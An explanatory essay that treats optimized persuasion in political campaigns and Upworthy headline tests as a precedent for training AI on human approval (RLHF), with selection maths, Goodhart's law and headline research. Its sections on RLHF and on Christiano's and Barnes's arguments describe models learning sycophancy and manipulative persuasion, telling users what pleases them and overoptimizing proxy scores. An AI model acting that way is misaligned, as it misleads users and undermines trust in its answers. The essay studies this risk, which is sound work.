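# Optimized persuasion in advertising, political campaigns and headlines as a precedent for AI trained on human approval

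## Testing messages on people, and the comparison with AI training

Optimized persuasion means testing several versions of a message on people and keeping the one that best produces the desired response. Advertisers, political campaigns and publishers have worked this way for decades. Companies that build chatbots now do something similar. They show people answers from a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of text to generate new text), ask which answers they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Some AI safety researchers expect this to produce systems that please people rather than tell them the truth.

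Advertisers, political campaigns and publishers have already done something like training AI on human approval, on a huge scale, by selecting messages that get a response. If this made headlines, fundraising emails or product claims less accurate, that is some evidence about what selecting AI answers for approval will do. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two processes are.

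### One test from start to finish

The basic tool is the A/B test, an experiment that shows different versions of a message, called variants, to randomly chosen groups and compares their responses. Fortune (2015) likens the assignment to flipping a coin for each person. Random assignment matters because if a website showed one page on weekdays and another at weekends, a gap in sign-ups might only mean that different people visit at weekends. With random groups, a gap too large to be due to chance must come from the difference between the pages.

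Dan Siroker ran analytics for Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign and later went into business selling testing software. His *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010) describes a December 2007 test of the campaign website's landing page. The team tried four labels for the sign-up button and six images or videos above it, making 24 combinations. Software showed each of 310,382 visitors one combination at random, so about 13,000 people saw each, and counted how many signed up. On the original page, 8.26% of visitors signed up. The best combination, a picture of the Obama family over a button reading "Learn More", raised this to 11.6%, and the campaign then showed it to everyone. Staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every image.

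Siroker values the change at $60 million, based on 2.88 million extra sign-ups and an average of $21 donated per email address. The gap in sign-ups is almost certainly real, since chance would almost never produce a three-point difference in groups that size. The dollar figure is less certain because it assumes that the improvement held for the rest of the campaign and that people who signed up only because of a nicer picture gave as much as everyone else.

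Sign-ups in this test were a proxy, meaning a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of the one they want. The campaign wanted money, volunteers and votes, but it measured email addresses, which it could count within days.

By Obama's second campaign such tests had become routine. The 2012 digital team ran about 500 of them on the campaign website, according to an interview with one of its members by Optimizely (2013), Siroker's company. One result shows how a variant can win by being less clear. According to the trade publication Econsultancy, the campaign at first invited donors to "Save your payment details now to make the process quicker next time". When it changed the text to "Now save your payment information", the share who did so rose by 20–30%. The team attributed the rise to donors mistaking an optional extra for the next step of the payment, but the test counted saved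 cards, and by that measure the new wording was better.

### The same steps in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, then follow a procedure much like Siroker's.

| Step | The campaign's A/B test | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Staff prepare 24 versions of a page | The model generates two or more answers to the same question |
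| Response | Each visitor signs up or leaves | A person picks the better answer |
| Score | Software works out the sign-up rate of each version | Developers fit a reward model to the choices |
| Change | The winning page goes to everyone | Training makes high-scoring answers more likely |

The reward model is the least familiar part. The campaign had only 24 pages, so it could measure each one directly. A language model can produce an endless number of answers, and nobody can rate them all. Developers therefore train a second model to predict human ratings or behaviour, and then optimize its score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way of fitting it, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score *r* and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

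P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted chance that people prefer A is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no separate term for truth, so true answers get higher scores only to the extent that the people choosing prefer them.

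In the last step, developers change the language model to raise its average score, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives where this ends up if the training works perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and two answers start out equally likely, the one that scores a point higher ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other, regardless of why it scored higher. The penalty is there because the score is "at best a proxy objective", as Lambert puts it, and pushing too hard on it makes the model worse.

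Lambert also warns that the answer people choose is often incorrect. They only have to prefer it to the other answers shown, which may all be wrong too. Preference data also reflects raters' biases, including a preference for answers that agree with or flatter them. A model that learns this bias shows sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Lambert notes that the instructions given to raters will often fail to cover it.

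Chatbot companies sometimes collect feedback in nearly the same way marketers do. They show ordinary users two answers and ask which they like better. Lambert compares this to how technology firms A/B test new features. Some companies train on these choices, and others only use them to compare models.

An overseer is the person or system whose judgement of an AI's output is used to train or check it. This can be a paid rater, a user clicking a thumbs-up, or another AI model rating answers in people's place. Some tasks don't require anyone's opinion, because a program can check whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Training on such checks has grown quickly, and RLHF is now only one stage among several. Any lessons from marketing for AI training apply mainly to answers that are harder to check.

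### The argument from precedent

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano illustrates the worry with a voter named Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. That method doesn't work for someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals, because it can search through vastly more strategies for achieving the measurable ones. One of his examples contrasts "persuading me" with "helping me figure out what's true".

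In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), Beth Barnes argues that a company could build a manipulative chatbot without intending to. If it trains on naive customer feedback, it will tend to get a system that tells people what they want to hear and reinforces what they already believe. In one of her scenarios, an assistant gets its best feedback on contentious topics when it makes a compelling case for the user's current position and a weak one for the other side, so it learns to do more of both. A company that did want to train for persuasion could easily get data by A/B testing advertisements, or by paying people to chat with the system and then report their opinions. Barnes calculates that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations.

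Put as a chain of steps, the argument goes like this:

1. People judge outputs, and their judgements decide which outputs the process favours.
2. On some questions, a false or slanted output pleases those people more than a true one.
3. The process is able to produce such outputs.
4. So optimization will find them, and stronger optimization will find more of them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is a claim about people. If raters looked everything up, slanted answers would lose and the same process would push towards accuracy. Evidence from other industries could help here, because they too have shown people variants and kept the ones that did best. Barnes briefly mentions one case, from a leaked report on Facebook troll farms that she suspects may be unreliable. According to the report, most of the people running these farms wanted money and had no political aim. They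 posted whatever got the most engagement (clicks, shares, comments and other measured behaviour towards content) and gradually moved towards misinformation because it did well.

Barnes is also sceptical about how well existing persuasion works, since political canvassing seems to have very small effects. The studies of propaganda she found mostly report shifts of one or two points of vote share, though usually after only minutes of exposure a week. She also expects small effects on evolutionary grounds, because people who were easy for strangers to manipulate would have fared badly. These are reasons to doubt that a chatbot could soon talk anyone into anything. They are much weaker objections to the four steps above, because a message can win a test without changing anybody's mind, as when an exaggerated headline gets more clicks.

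Christiano's essay goes much further than this. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) breaks the first of the essay's two parts into five claims. The last is that by the time the proxies fail, AI systems will hold so much influence that humanity can't take it back. The history of advertising is somewhat relevant to the early claims, that measurable goals are easier to pursue and that machine learning is especially good at pursuing them, but it is barely relevant to the last.

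### Attention, action, belief and approval

A test can select messages for at least four different responses, which discussions of "persuasion" often fail to distinguish. Attention is a click or a view. Action is a purchase, donation or signature. Belief is a changed opinion, which researchers usually measure by asking people before and after they see the message. Considered approval is a judgement that an answer is good. Headline tests mostly select for attention, and the Obama campaign's test selected for action. RLHF is supposed to select for considered approval, but a user who taps a thumbs-up in the middle of a chat may not have thought much about the answer.

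The differences matter for accuracy. Someone deciding whether to click has not read the article yet, so a misleading headline doesn't hurt the publisher at that moment. A rater can see the whole answer and may know the subject, which makes errors easier to catch. Even belief is hard to measure. Barnes points out that an opinion given right after a conversation may not last and may not be what the person really thinks.

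The best evidence that a message's effect on one response need not predict its effect on another comes from research on AI chatbots. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies with a total of 14,779 British adults. AI models chatted with them for about seven minutes, either on a neutral topic or to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions. The researchers measured whether people came to support the petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. Persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, but the versions that increased support most were not the ones that increased signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion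 strategies.

Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The strategies also increased signatures by similar amounts, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The results for one strategy are more informative. When the models packed the conversation with information about the issue, they were among the most effective at raising support but the least effective at getting signatures. An exploratory analysis suggests this happened because opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

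So evidence about belief can mislead about action, even with the same chatbots and petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared only belief and action, not attention or considered approval. Drawing conclusions about chatbot ratings from headline clicks is a bigger leap than the inference from belief to action that failed here, and it needs its own evidence.

### What would count as drift from accuracy

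Drift from accuracy is a fall in the truthfulness of content caused by selecting it for the response it gets. To test for it, a researcher needs a measure of truth that doesn't depend on the response, and has to apply it both before and after the optimization. Suppose the measure is the share of a message's factual claims that a fact-checker confirms. Then:

drift = average accuracy before selection − average accuracy after selection

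A positive number means that accuracy fell. The fall can be attributed to selection only if nothing else changed in the meantime, such as the writers or the subject matter. The cleanest method is to compare the winners from a single batch of variants with the whole batch.

An increase in persuasion is not enough to show drift. The Obama page gained 40% more sign-ups from a family picture and two words on a button, neither of which made a claim that could be false. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* explains that in two prominent 2025 studies of chatbots, in *Science* and *Nature*, "persuasive" meant that people's positions shifted between surveys taken before and after the conversation. Either a true or a false argument can cause that shift.

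The choice of measure can also determine whether a study finds drift. Neither version of the campaign's payment text was false, so a fact-checker counting false statements would find no drift, but a researcher who asked donors whether they thought they *had* to save their card details would probably find quite a lot.

The comparison also depends on what things were like before optimization. Clarke had given US predictive policing software, which is biased against people of colour, as an example of a harmful proxy. In a comment on Clarke's essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah asked whether people would choose the alternative on reflection if it meant more crime, higher costs and human bias instead. Headlines raise the same difficulty, since editors exaggerated long before anyone could count clicks. A misleading headline that wins an A/B test is evidence of drift only if the headlines it beat,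 or the one the editor would have run without a test, were more accurate.

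## How much a test can select, and when selection costs accuracy

A misleading headline can only win a test if somebody wrote it and the test is precise enough to detect its extra clicks. How far accuracy can fall therefore depends on the number of variants, how much they differ and how noisy the measurement is. A short calculation shows how these affect the outcome of best-of-*n* selection, which means measuring *n* candidates and keeping the highest scorer.

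### The gain in clicks

Suppose an editor writes *n* headlines for a story. Each has a true click-through rate, meaning the clicks per showing it would get from an unlimited audience. Assume these true rates are normally distributed with standard deviation *s*. The test adds a chance error to each rate, also normal, with standard deviation *e*. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).

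On average, the winner's measured rate exceeds the batch average by m(n)·√(s² + e²), where m(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m(n) is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 1.97 for 25.

Only part of that lead is real, because the winner probably had some luck. To estimate the real part, multiply the lead by s²/(s² + e²), the share of the variation in measured rates that comes from true differences. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) describes this correction, called shrinkage, as a standard baseline for companies that run many tests. Multiplying the two expressions gives:

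expected gain = m(n) · s² / √(s² + e²)

For two variants, this matches the formula that Feit and Berman (2018) derived in *Test & Roll* for the extra profit per customer from choosing the better of two marketing messages.

*LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) reports that 77,245 test headlines on the news site Upworthy got 3.74 million clicks from 277 million views. That is about 3,600 views per headline and a click rate of about 1.4%. The chance error in a rate *p* measured over *v* views is √(p(1 − p)/v), or about 0.2 percentage points here. These totals aren't enough to calculate *s*, so the 0.3 points used here is an assumption. With that value, the best of four headlines gains 1.03 × 0.09/0.36, or about 0.26 points, which is 18% more clicks than a headline picked at random would get.

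Each extra variant helps less than the one before. The best of 25 headlines gains 0.49 points if each gets 3,500 views, but that takes 87,500 views, and few stories get enough readers to allow that. If the editor splits the original 14,000 views among 25 headlines, each gets 560, the error rises to 0.5 points, and the gain falls to 0.30 points.

### Why winners do worse after the test

In the four-headline example, the winner's measured lead averages 0.37 points, but its true lead averages 0.26. Its click rate will therefore drop by about 0.11 points after the test even if readers haven't changed, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

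Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two versions of the winner's curse in *Valuing Winners*. The selective winner's curse is the winner's measured rate minus its own true rate, which is 0.11 points here. The global winner's curse is the winner's measured rate minus the true rate of the best headline in the batch, which is 0.06 points. The difference of 0.05 points is the regret, or the clicks lost because a lucky headline sometimes beats the best one.

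The bias grows with the noise and shrinks as true effects get larger, according to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026). It was probably small in the Obama sign-up test, where the chance error for each page was about a quarter of a percentage point and the winner led the original by more than three points. In a typical headline test the bias is much larger relative to the gain, so anyone who judges a clickbait headline by its winning score will overestimate its effect.

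Picking the wrong variant often makes little difference. Feit and Berman fitted their model to 2,101 website tests and found that the most profitable test for a page with 100,000 visitors shows each of two versions to only 2,284 people. They calculate that this test picks the worse page 10% of the time but still captures 90.7% of the possible gain over choosing at random, because most mistakes happen when the pages are nearly equal. A company can therefore select quite strongly with tests too small to meet scientific standards.

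### Moving traffic during the test

An ordinary A/B test keeps showing people the weak variants until it ends, while a bandit algorithm shifts traffic towards the better ones as results come in. One common version, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), adds a bonus to each headline's measured click rate and shows the headline with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a headline gets more views, so new headlines get a chance and bad ones soon lose their traffic.

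Bandits help more when there are many variants. With only two, their advantage over a fixed test can be tiny. In Feit and Berman's website example, another kind of bandit gets 69,672 clicks on average, compared with 69,536 for the best fixed test and 69,693 for someone who knew the better page from the start.

LOLA, short for LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm, gives the bandit a head start:

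1. Developers train a language model on past tests to predict a headline's click rate.
2. The algorithm treats each prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier views.
3. It calculates one UCB total from real views alone and another that includes the imaginary ones, then uses the lower. This stops a headline that the model badly overrates from taking too much traffic.
4. It shows the headline with the highest resulting score, records whether the reader clicks, and repeats.

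The language model was a small version of Llama 3, far weaker than current models. By itself it picked the best headline in 46.9% of tests, compared with 33% for random guessing. Ye and colleagues then simulated readers' clicks to compare LOLA with the alternatives.

| Average views per headline | LOLA's extra clicks over a fixed test | Over UCB | Over the model's predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
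| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

The predictions help most when there is little traffic, and real clicks matter more as they accumulate. The simulation treated each headline's measured click rate as its true rate. Measured rates vary more than true ones, so the differences between methods may be smaller in practice.

Bandits get more of the audience to the winning headline sooner, which matters for news stories that go stale within a day or two. But they don't raise the maximum gain from *n* headlines, which even with perfect knowledge is only m(n)·s, or 0.31 points in the four-headline example. LOLA's predictor, in effect a reward model for clicks, could raise that maximum. Scoring one more headline takes very little compute, so a publisher could use the predictor to screen thousands of drafts before showing any to readers.

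### The effect on accuracy

Now suppose that fact-checkers give each headline an accuracy score. Let *r* be the correlation between accuracy and true click rate among the candidates. If both are normally distributed, a headline whose true click rate is one standard deviation above average has an expected accuracy score *r* standard deviations above average, or below it if *r* is negative.

The winner's expected true gain is m(n)·s²/√(s² + e²). Dividing by *s* puts this in standard deviations, and multiplying by *r* turns it into a change in accuracy:

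shift in average accuracy = r · m(n) · √(s² / (s² + e²))

In the four-headline example, the square root is 0.83. If *r* is −0.2, the shift is −0.2 × 1.03 × 0.83, or about −0.17 standard deviations. If accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 10 on a 100-point scale, the winners will average 1.7 points lower than the whole batch.

If *r* were +0.2, the same test would raise accuracy by the same amount, and if *r* were zero, choosing among a thousand variants wouldn't change average accuracy. The sign and size of *r* have to be measured, because exaggeration might attract clicks, but so might a specific and correct detail. *r* may also differ between publishers and subjects.

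Researchers can estimate the shift without knowing *s* or *e*. Noise weakens the correlation between accuracy and *measured* click rate by exactly the square-root factor, so multiplying that correlation by m(n) gives the estimate. Reliably detecting a correlation of −0.2 takes about 200 headlines.

The damage also depends on how much the candidates differ in accuracy. If an editor throws out every false or slanted draft before the test, the remaining headlines will have similar accuracy scores, so picking the winner does little harm even if *r* is strongly negative.

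### What happens over repeated rounds

In this example, the winner of a single test is on average 0.17 standard deviations less accurate than its batch. If writers draft each new batch as they did before, later tests will show the same average gap, but the batches themselves won't get less accurate.

Drafts become less accurate over time if writers imitate past winners, because each batch then starts from where the last one ended. If new drafts match the previous winner's accuracy on average and vary as much as before, average accuracy falls by 1.7 standard deviations over ten rounds. If they keep only half of the difference between the winner and its batch's average, the fall is about 0.9. At Upworthy, editors either published the best-performing package of headline and image or kept modifying packages to improve their results, according to *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information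 spreading on a social network* (2024). Losses in accuracy can accumulate through this repeated modification.

The process slows if writers copy winners without adding anything new. Their drafts become more alike, so *s* shrinks and each test has less to select from. Copying is built into RLHF, because the model updated in one round generates the answers for the next.

### A common scale for selection pressure

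AI researchers also use best-of-*n* selection, in which they generate *n* answers to a question, score them with a reward model and keep the one that scores highest. They measure the strength of this selection with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual answers. If selection makes an answer *r* times as likely, the KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of *r* over the selected answers, measured in nats.

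The formula for best-of-*n* follows from ranks. Let *u* be an answer's percentile among everything the model might produce, written as a number from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of *n* makes an answer at percentile *u* n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. The average of log *u* among winners is −1/n, so:

KL divergence = log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The table applies this to the headline example, with 3,500 views per headline and the assumed values of *s* and *r*.

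| Variants | m(n) | Gain in click rate (points) | Accuracy shift if r = −0.2 (standard deviations) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.14 | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.49 | −0.33 | 2.26 |

The nats describe selection by measured score, so they don't depend on how much of that score is luck. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also proved that the formula is an upper bound. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true figure never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to come up twice, as with most headlines.

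Developers of language models have gone much further than 2.26 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before performance on the true objective began to decline. Best-of-*n* would need an *n* of about 60,000 to reach 10 nats. One test of four headlines selects far less, but selection compounds quickly when writers imitate past winners. If the measurements had no noise and each new draft came from the same distribution as past winners, two rounds of best-of-four would equal best-of-16, and eight rounds would equal best-of-65,536.

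The same amount of selection, measured in nats, can have different effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-*n* both to improve answers and to over-optimize them, meaning to raise the reward model's score while true quality falls.

Recent experiments suggest that the simple headline model describes AI training surprisingly well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a large AI model in place of human raters to compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained much smaller reward models on those comparisons. With *M* comparisons and a limit of *K* nats, true quality improved roughly in proportion to √min(log M, K), with R² between 97% and 99%. This is what one would expect from picking among independent normal draws using noisy feedback.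 Under this law, when feedback is the limit, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion.

### When the bell curve doesn't fit

All these calculations assume normal distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) fitted a normal distribution to the effects in Upworthy's headline tests and found that unusually large effects were more common than the distribution predicted. If those effects are real, the formula can underestimate how much a publisher gains by picking winners.

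Heavy tails are more dangerous in the gap between the proxy and the real goal. Chance error in a test averages out over thousands of views and stays close to normally distributed, but the gap between clicks and what a publisher values might have heavy tails, because an occasional false headline could get an enormous number of clicks.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus an independent discrepancy. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring candidates falls towards zero as selection tightens, but extremely slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, that correlation becomes negative, and selecting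 harder makes the outcome worse. They suggest that in such cases even a measure that correlates with the goal at 0.99 is safe only for selecting down to roughly the top 14%, and best-of-25 is stricter than that because it keeps only the top 4%.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for the limit of extreme selection. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of the selected candidates falls back to the average for all candidates, even as the measured score keeps rising. Independence is a strong assumption, since exaggeration might be most common in stories that are worth little. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence doesn't change the basic result when both tails are light. They also give an example with a heavy-tailed error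 in which over-optimization does occur.

The correlation *r* can also change as selection gets stronger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term extremal Goodhart for cases where optimization reaches a range in which the old relationship no longer holds. Weaker optimization may not reveal the change. The most clickable of four ordinary headlines may be the best written, and *r* could be zero or positive, but the top few of 60,000 may have got there by promising something the article doesn't contain. An estimate of *r* from ordinary A/B tests is therefore much weaker evidence about a model trained to 10 nats than about other ordinary A/B tests.

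## Headlines tuned for clicks

Upworthy, the source of the click rates in the examples above, started in 2012. Its staff repackaged videos and articles from elsewhere on the internet under new headlines. By the end of 2013 journalists were calling it the fastest-growing media company in the world, and other publishers were copying its style.

### From 25 headlines to one

Editors at Upworthy commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). They then tested the most promising ones against each other, with an average of 4.3 headlines per test.

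*The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes how Upworthy ran its tests, one at a time. When someone opened a page, the software chose a variant at random and displayed it as a link to another article. Editors watched a dashboard of views and clicks, and stopped the test when they felt they knew enough. They then used their chosen headline across the site, or wrote new variants and tested again. Sometimes they chose a headline that hadn't come first in the test.

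Nobody calculated in advance how many views a test needed. Stopping a test by intuition makes the winner's curse worse, because an editor is most tempted to stop when chance has inflated the leading headline's click rate.

Clicks were therefore used to choose among only about four headlines. Editors had already narrowed the 25 candidates to those few by guessing which would get the most clicks. If their guesses had been perfect, the whole process would have been as strong as best-of-25. They were probably far from perfect, given how wrong the Obama campaign's staff were about their videos.

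In one Upworthy test, four headlines advertised the same story about a little girl and some cartoons. The winner, with a click rate of 1.10%, was "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" (typo in the original). The loser, at 0.66%, was about how the girl's remarks revealed something troubling about the world. Both headlines contain almost nothing that a fact-checker could check.

### The archive and its faulty months

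Upworthy merged with Good Worldwide, which later gave researchers the test results. The public archive covers January 2013 to April 2015. It holds 32,487 tests of 150,817 headline-and-image packages, which received 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks.

In June 2024 the archive's creators announced that 22% of the tests might not have been properly randomized. Matias (2024) traces the problem to a probable fault in the site's cache, which stores copies of pages to handle heavy traffic. Between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014, the cache seems to have stored one variant and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, then stored another. Lunchtime readers might therefore have seen a different headline from evening readers.

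The archive's creators warned seven teams that had published causal research using it, and the teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. No finding changed materially, which isn't surprising, since a result that holds across thousands of tests rarely depends on a fifth of them. The fault probably mattered more to Upworthy, because its editors were relying on the test results during the months when the company became famous. Some headlines may have won because of the hour at which people saw them.

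### Negative words

Robertson and colleagues asked whether negative words attract clicks. They started with 22,743 tests containing about 105,000 variants, and kept 12,448 tests and 53,699 headlines after applying a filter they had chosen in advance. They used software to count the positive and negative words in each headline, and a statistical model to relate these counts to clicks among headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

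Random assignment can show that one headline beat another, but not which word made the difference. A writer who adds "awful" to a headline probably changes other things too. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity and found similar results with two other word lists, but other differences between the headlines could still explain part of the effect.

The effect is also small. One more negative word would bring roughly one extra click in a typical headline's 3,800 views. The earlier formula for shifts in accuracy works for any property of a headline, so it can estimate how much negativity the tests selected for:

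1. A headline one standard deviation more negative than average got about 1.5% more clicks.
2. If true click rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as assumed earlier, that is about 21% of the average rate. The correlation between negativity and true click rate is then about 1.5/21, or 0.07.
3. Choosing the best of four raises negativity by 0.07 × 1.03 × 0.83, or 0.06 standard deviations. This comes to about one extra negative word for every 25 headlines.

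Upworthy's headlines averaged about 0.4 negative words each. If writers had fully imitated past winners, that average would have doubled in about ten rounds, but the tested headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

The target of negative words may matter more than their number. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, which also uses Upworthy's tests, found that negative language raised clicks by 14.1% when it was about a group the reader doesn't belong to, but by only 1.6% when it was about the reader's own group.

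### Other sites, other readers

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* analysed more than 150,000 headline tests from 398 news platforms and found that negative wording had no effect on clicks on average. The effect varied widely between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why.

Five experiments with 8,369 people then investigated the cause. In some, participants imagined wanting either trustworthy or entertaining news, then rated how likely they were to read headlines such as "NASA's Costly Mars Gamble Raises Eyebrows Across Nation", or a plain version announcing a briefing on the mission. People who wanted trustworthy news tended to take negative wording as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and it made them less willing to read on, even when the topic was important. For people who wanted entertainment, the same wording could make a headline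 more appealing.

These were ratings of imagined choices, so they are weaker evidence about real clicks than the field tests. But they suggest how both sets of results could be right. Many of Upworthy's readers arrived through links on social media, and perhaps they mostly wanted to be entertained. The archive can't confirm this because it has no data on individual readers. If this explanation is correct, the same testing method will make headlines more negative at one publisher and less negative at another, depending on what their readers want.

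Readers who dislike a manipulative tone don't necessarily protect accuracy, though. They are reacting to how a headline sounds, which doesn't determine whether it is true.

*Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) reports that social media users were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles, based on 95,282 articles from four US and UK news sites. A publisher that counts shares may therefore have more reason to be negative than one that counts clicks. But the study compared different articles, not randomized versions of the same one, so the negative articles may have been shared more because their news was more important.

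### Simple wording and curiosity gaps

In *Reading dies in complexity*, Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024) studied 7,371 headline tests from the Washington Post, as well as tests from Upworthy. The Post's software used a bandit algorithm and declared a winner once it reached 95% confidence. If it hadn't reached that level after 20 minutes, it chose whichever headline was ahead.

Simpler headlines got more clicks at both the Post and Upworthy. Shulman and colleagues scored simplicity by common words, readability, informal style and length, then compared the simplest and most complex headline in each test. The correlation between the gap in simplicity and the gap in clicks was only 0.055 at the Post and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity explains well under 1% of the variation in the gap in clicks.

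A survey experiment with 524 people produced a larger difference. Each person saw ten headlines and chose one to read. When four of the ten were in simple language, people chose one of those four 34.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% when the four were in complex language. They also recognized phrases from the simple headlines better afterwards. Professional writers showed no preference for simple headlines, which is one reason to doubt that editors can predict what readers will click.

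Selecting for simplicity could give readers a more accurate idea of what a headline said. It could also mislead them if it favored headlines that left out a necessary qualification, such as "in mice". Todd Rogers, who co-wrote the study, recommends the simpler of two headlines when both make sense and are accurate, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Readers of online news prefer simple headlines, research suggests*. An editor following his rule has to check accuracy before choosing the simpler headline.

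*Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023) compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Longer headlines did better, as did those with negative emotion words or pronouns such as "I", "she" and "they", while headlines with "we" did worse. Before seeing the main data, Gligorić and colleagues predicted that more readable headlines would do worse, but Shulman and colleagues later found the opposite in the same archive.

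Upworthy was best known for curiosity-gap headlines, which hold back information so that people click to get it. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine earlier results on whether this works. The headlines lowered interest in three, raised it in two, and had no clear effect in four.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that both too little and too much information put readers off. They used software to score each headline from 0 to 5 for concreteness, based on a dictionary of human ratings in which "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62. Names of people, places and organizations also got 5. When 176 people rated a sample of 320 headlines, their average ratings correlated at 0.61 with the software's scores.

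The results from 8,977 tests fitted this idea. More concrete headlines got more clicks when the headlines in a test were vague overall, but fewer when they were already very concrete. One of Upworthy's early successes was a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which got 17 million views after the company renamed it "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got". The new caption gives people a reason to care about Zach Wahls but leaves out what he says.

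So testing for clicks doesn't make headlines vaguer without limit. But a concrete headline can still be false. One announcing the death of a named senator would get a high score for concreteness even if the senator were alive.

### Did the winners mislead people?

None of these studies measured whether winning headlines misled anyone. They counted negative words, pronouns, common words or concrete nouns, which software can do from the headline alone. To judge accuracy, somebody has to compare the headline with the article, and preferably the article with the facts.

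The archive makes this difficult because it includes the opening of each story but not the images that people saw beside the headlines, and it doesn't record what readers believed or what they did after clicking. Its creators have searched Upworthy's site and the Internet Archive for missing material, but according to the Upworthy Research Archive's website, they can fill the gaps for only some of the tests.

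The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Journalism* describes a study of around 40 million English-language headlines from the past two decades, which found a shift from concise wording to wording that invites clicks. Click counts may have helped cause this shift, but it doesn't show that headlines became less accurate, because a headline can become more inviting without becoming less true. Upworthy's click rates fell over time, perhaps as readers got used to its headline style, and in 2016 Facebook began showing such headlines to fewer people.

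Reading an article doesn't fully undo the effect of a misleading headline. *Framing the News* (Smoak, Barideaux and Christ, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies. In one, by Carcioppolo and colleagues, people recognized and understood more of an article when its headline was accurate than when it was exaggerated or a clickbait question, and correct information in the article wasn't enough to undo the effect. Ecker and colleagues likewise found that a misleading headline often continued to influence readers after the article had corrected it.

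A headline seems to do less harm when its tone clashes with the article than when it misrepresents the facts. Smoak and colleagues gave students an article about censorship with a headline that either matched or clashed with its tone, keeping the facts the same. The clash affected comprehension in one sample but not in another, and the headline's tone made no significant difference to readers' impressions of the article.

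Participants in all of these experiments read the article. At Upworthy's average click rate, a headline appeared about 70 times for every click. Some of the visitors who didn't click never scrolled far enough to notice the headline, but many others must have read only the headline, so they would have missed any correction in the article. A click test records only that they didn't click, not whether they came away believing something false.

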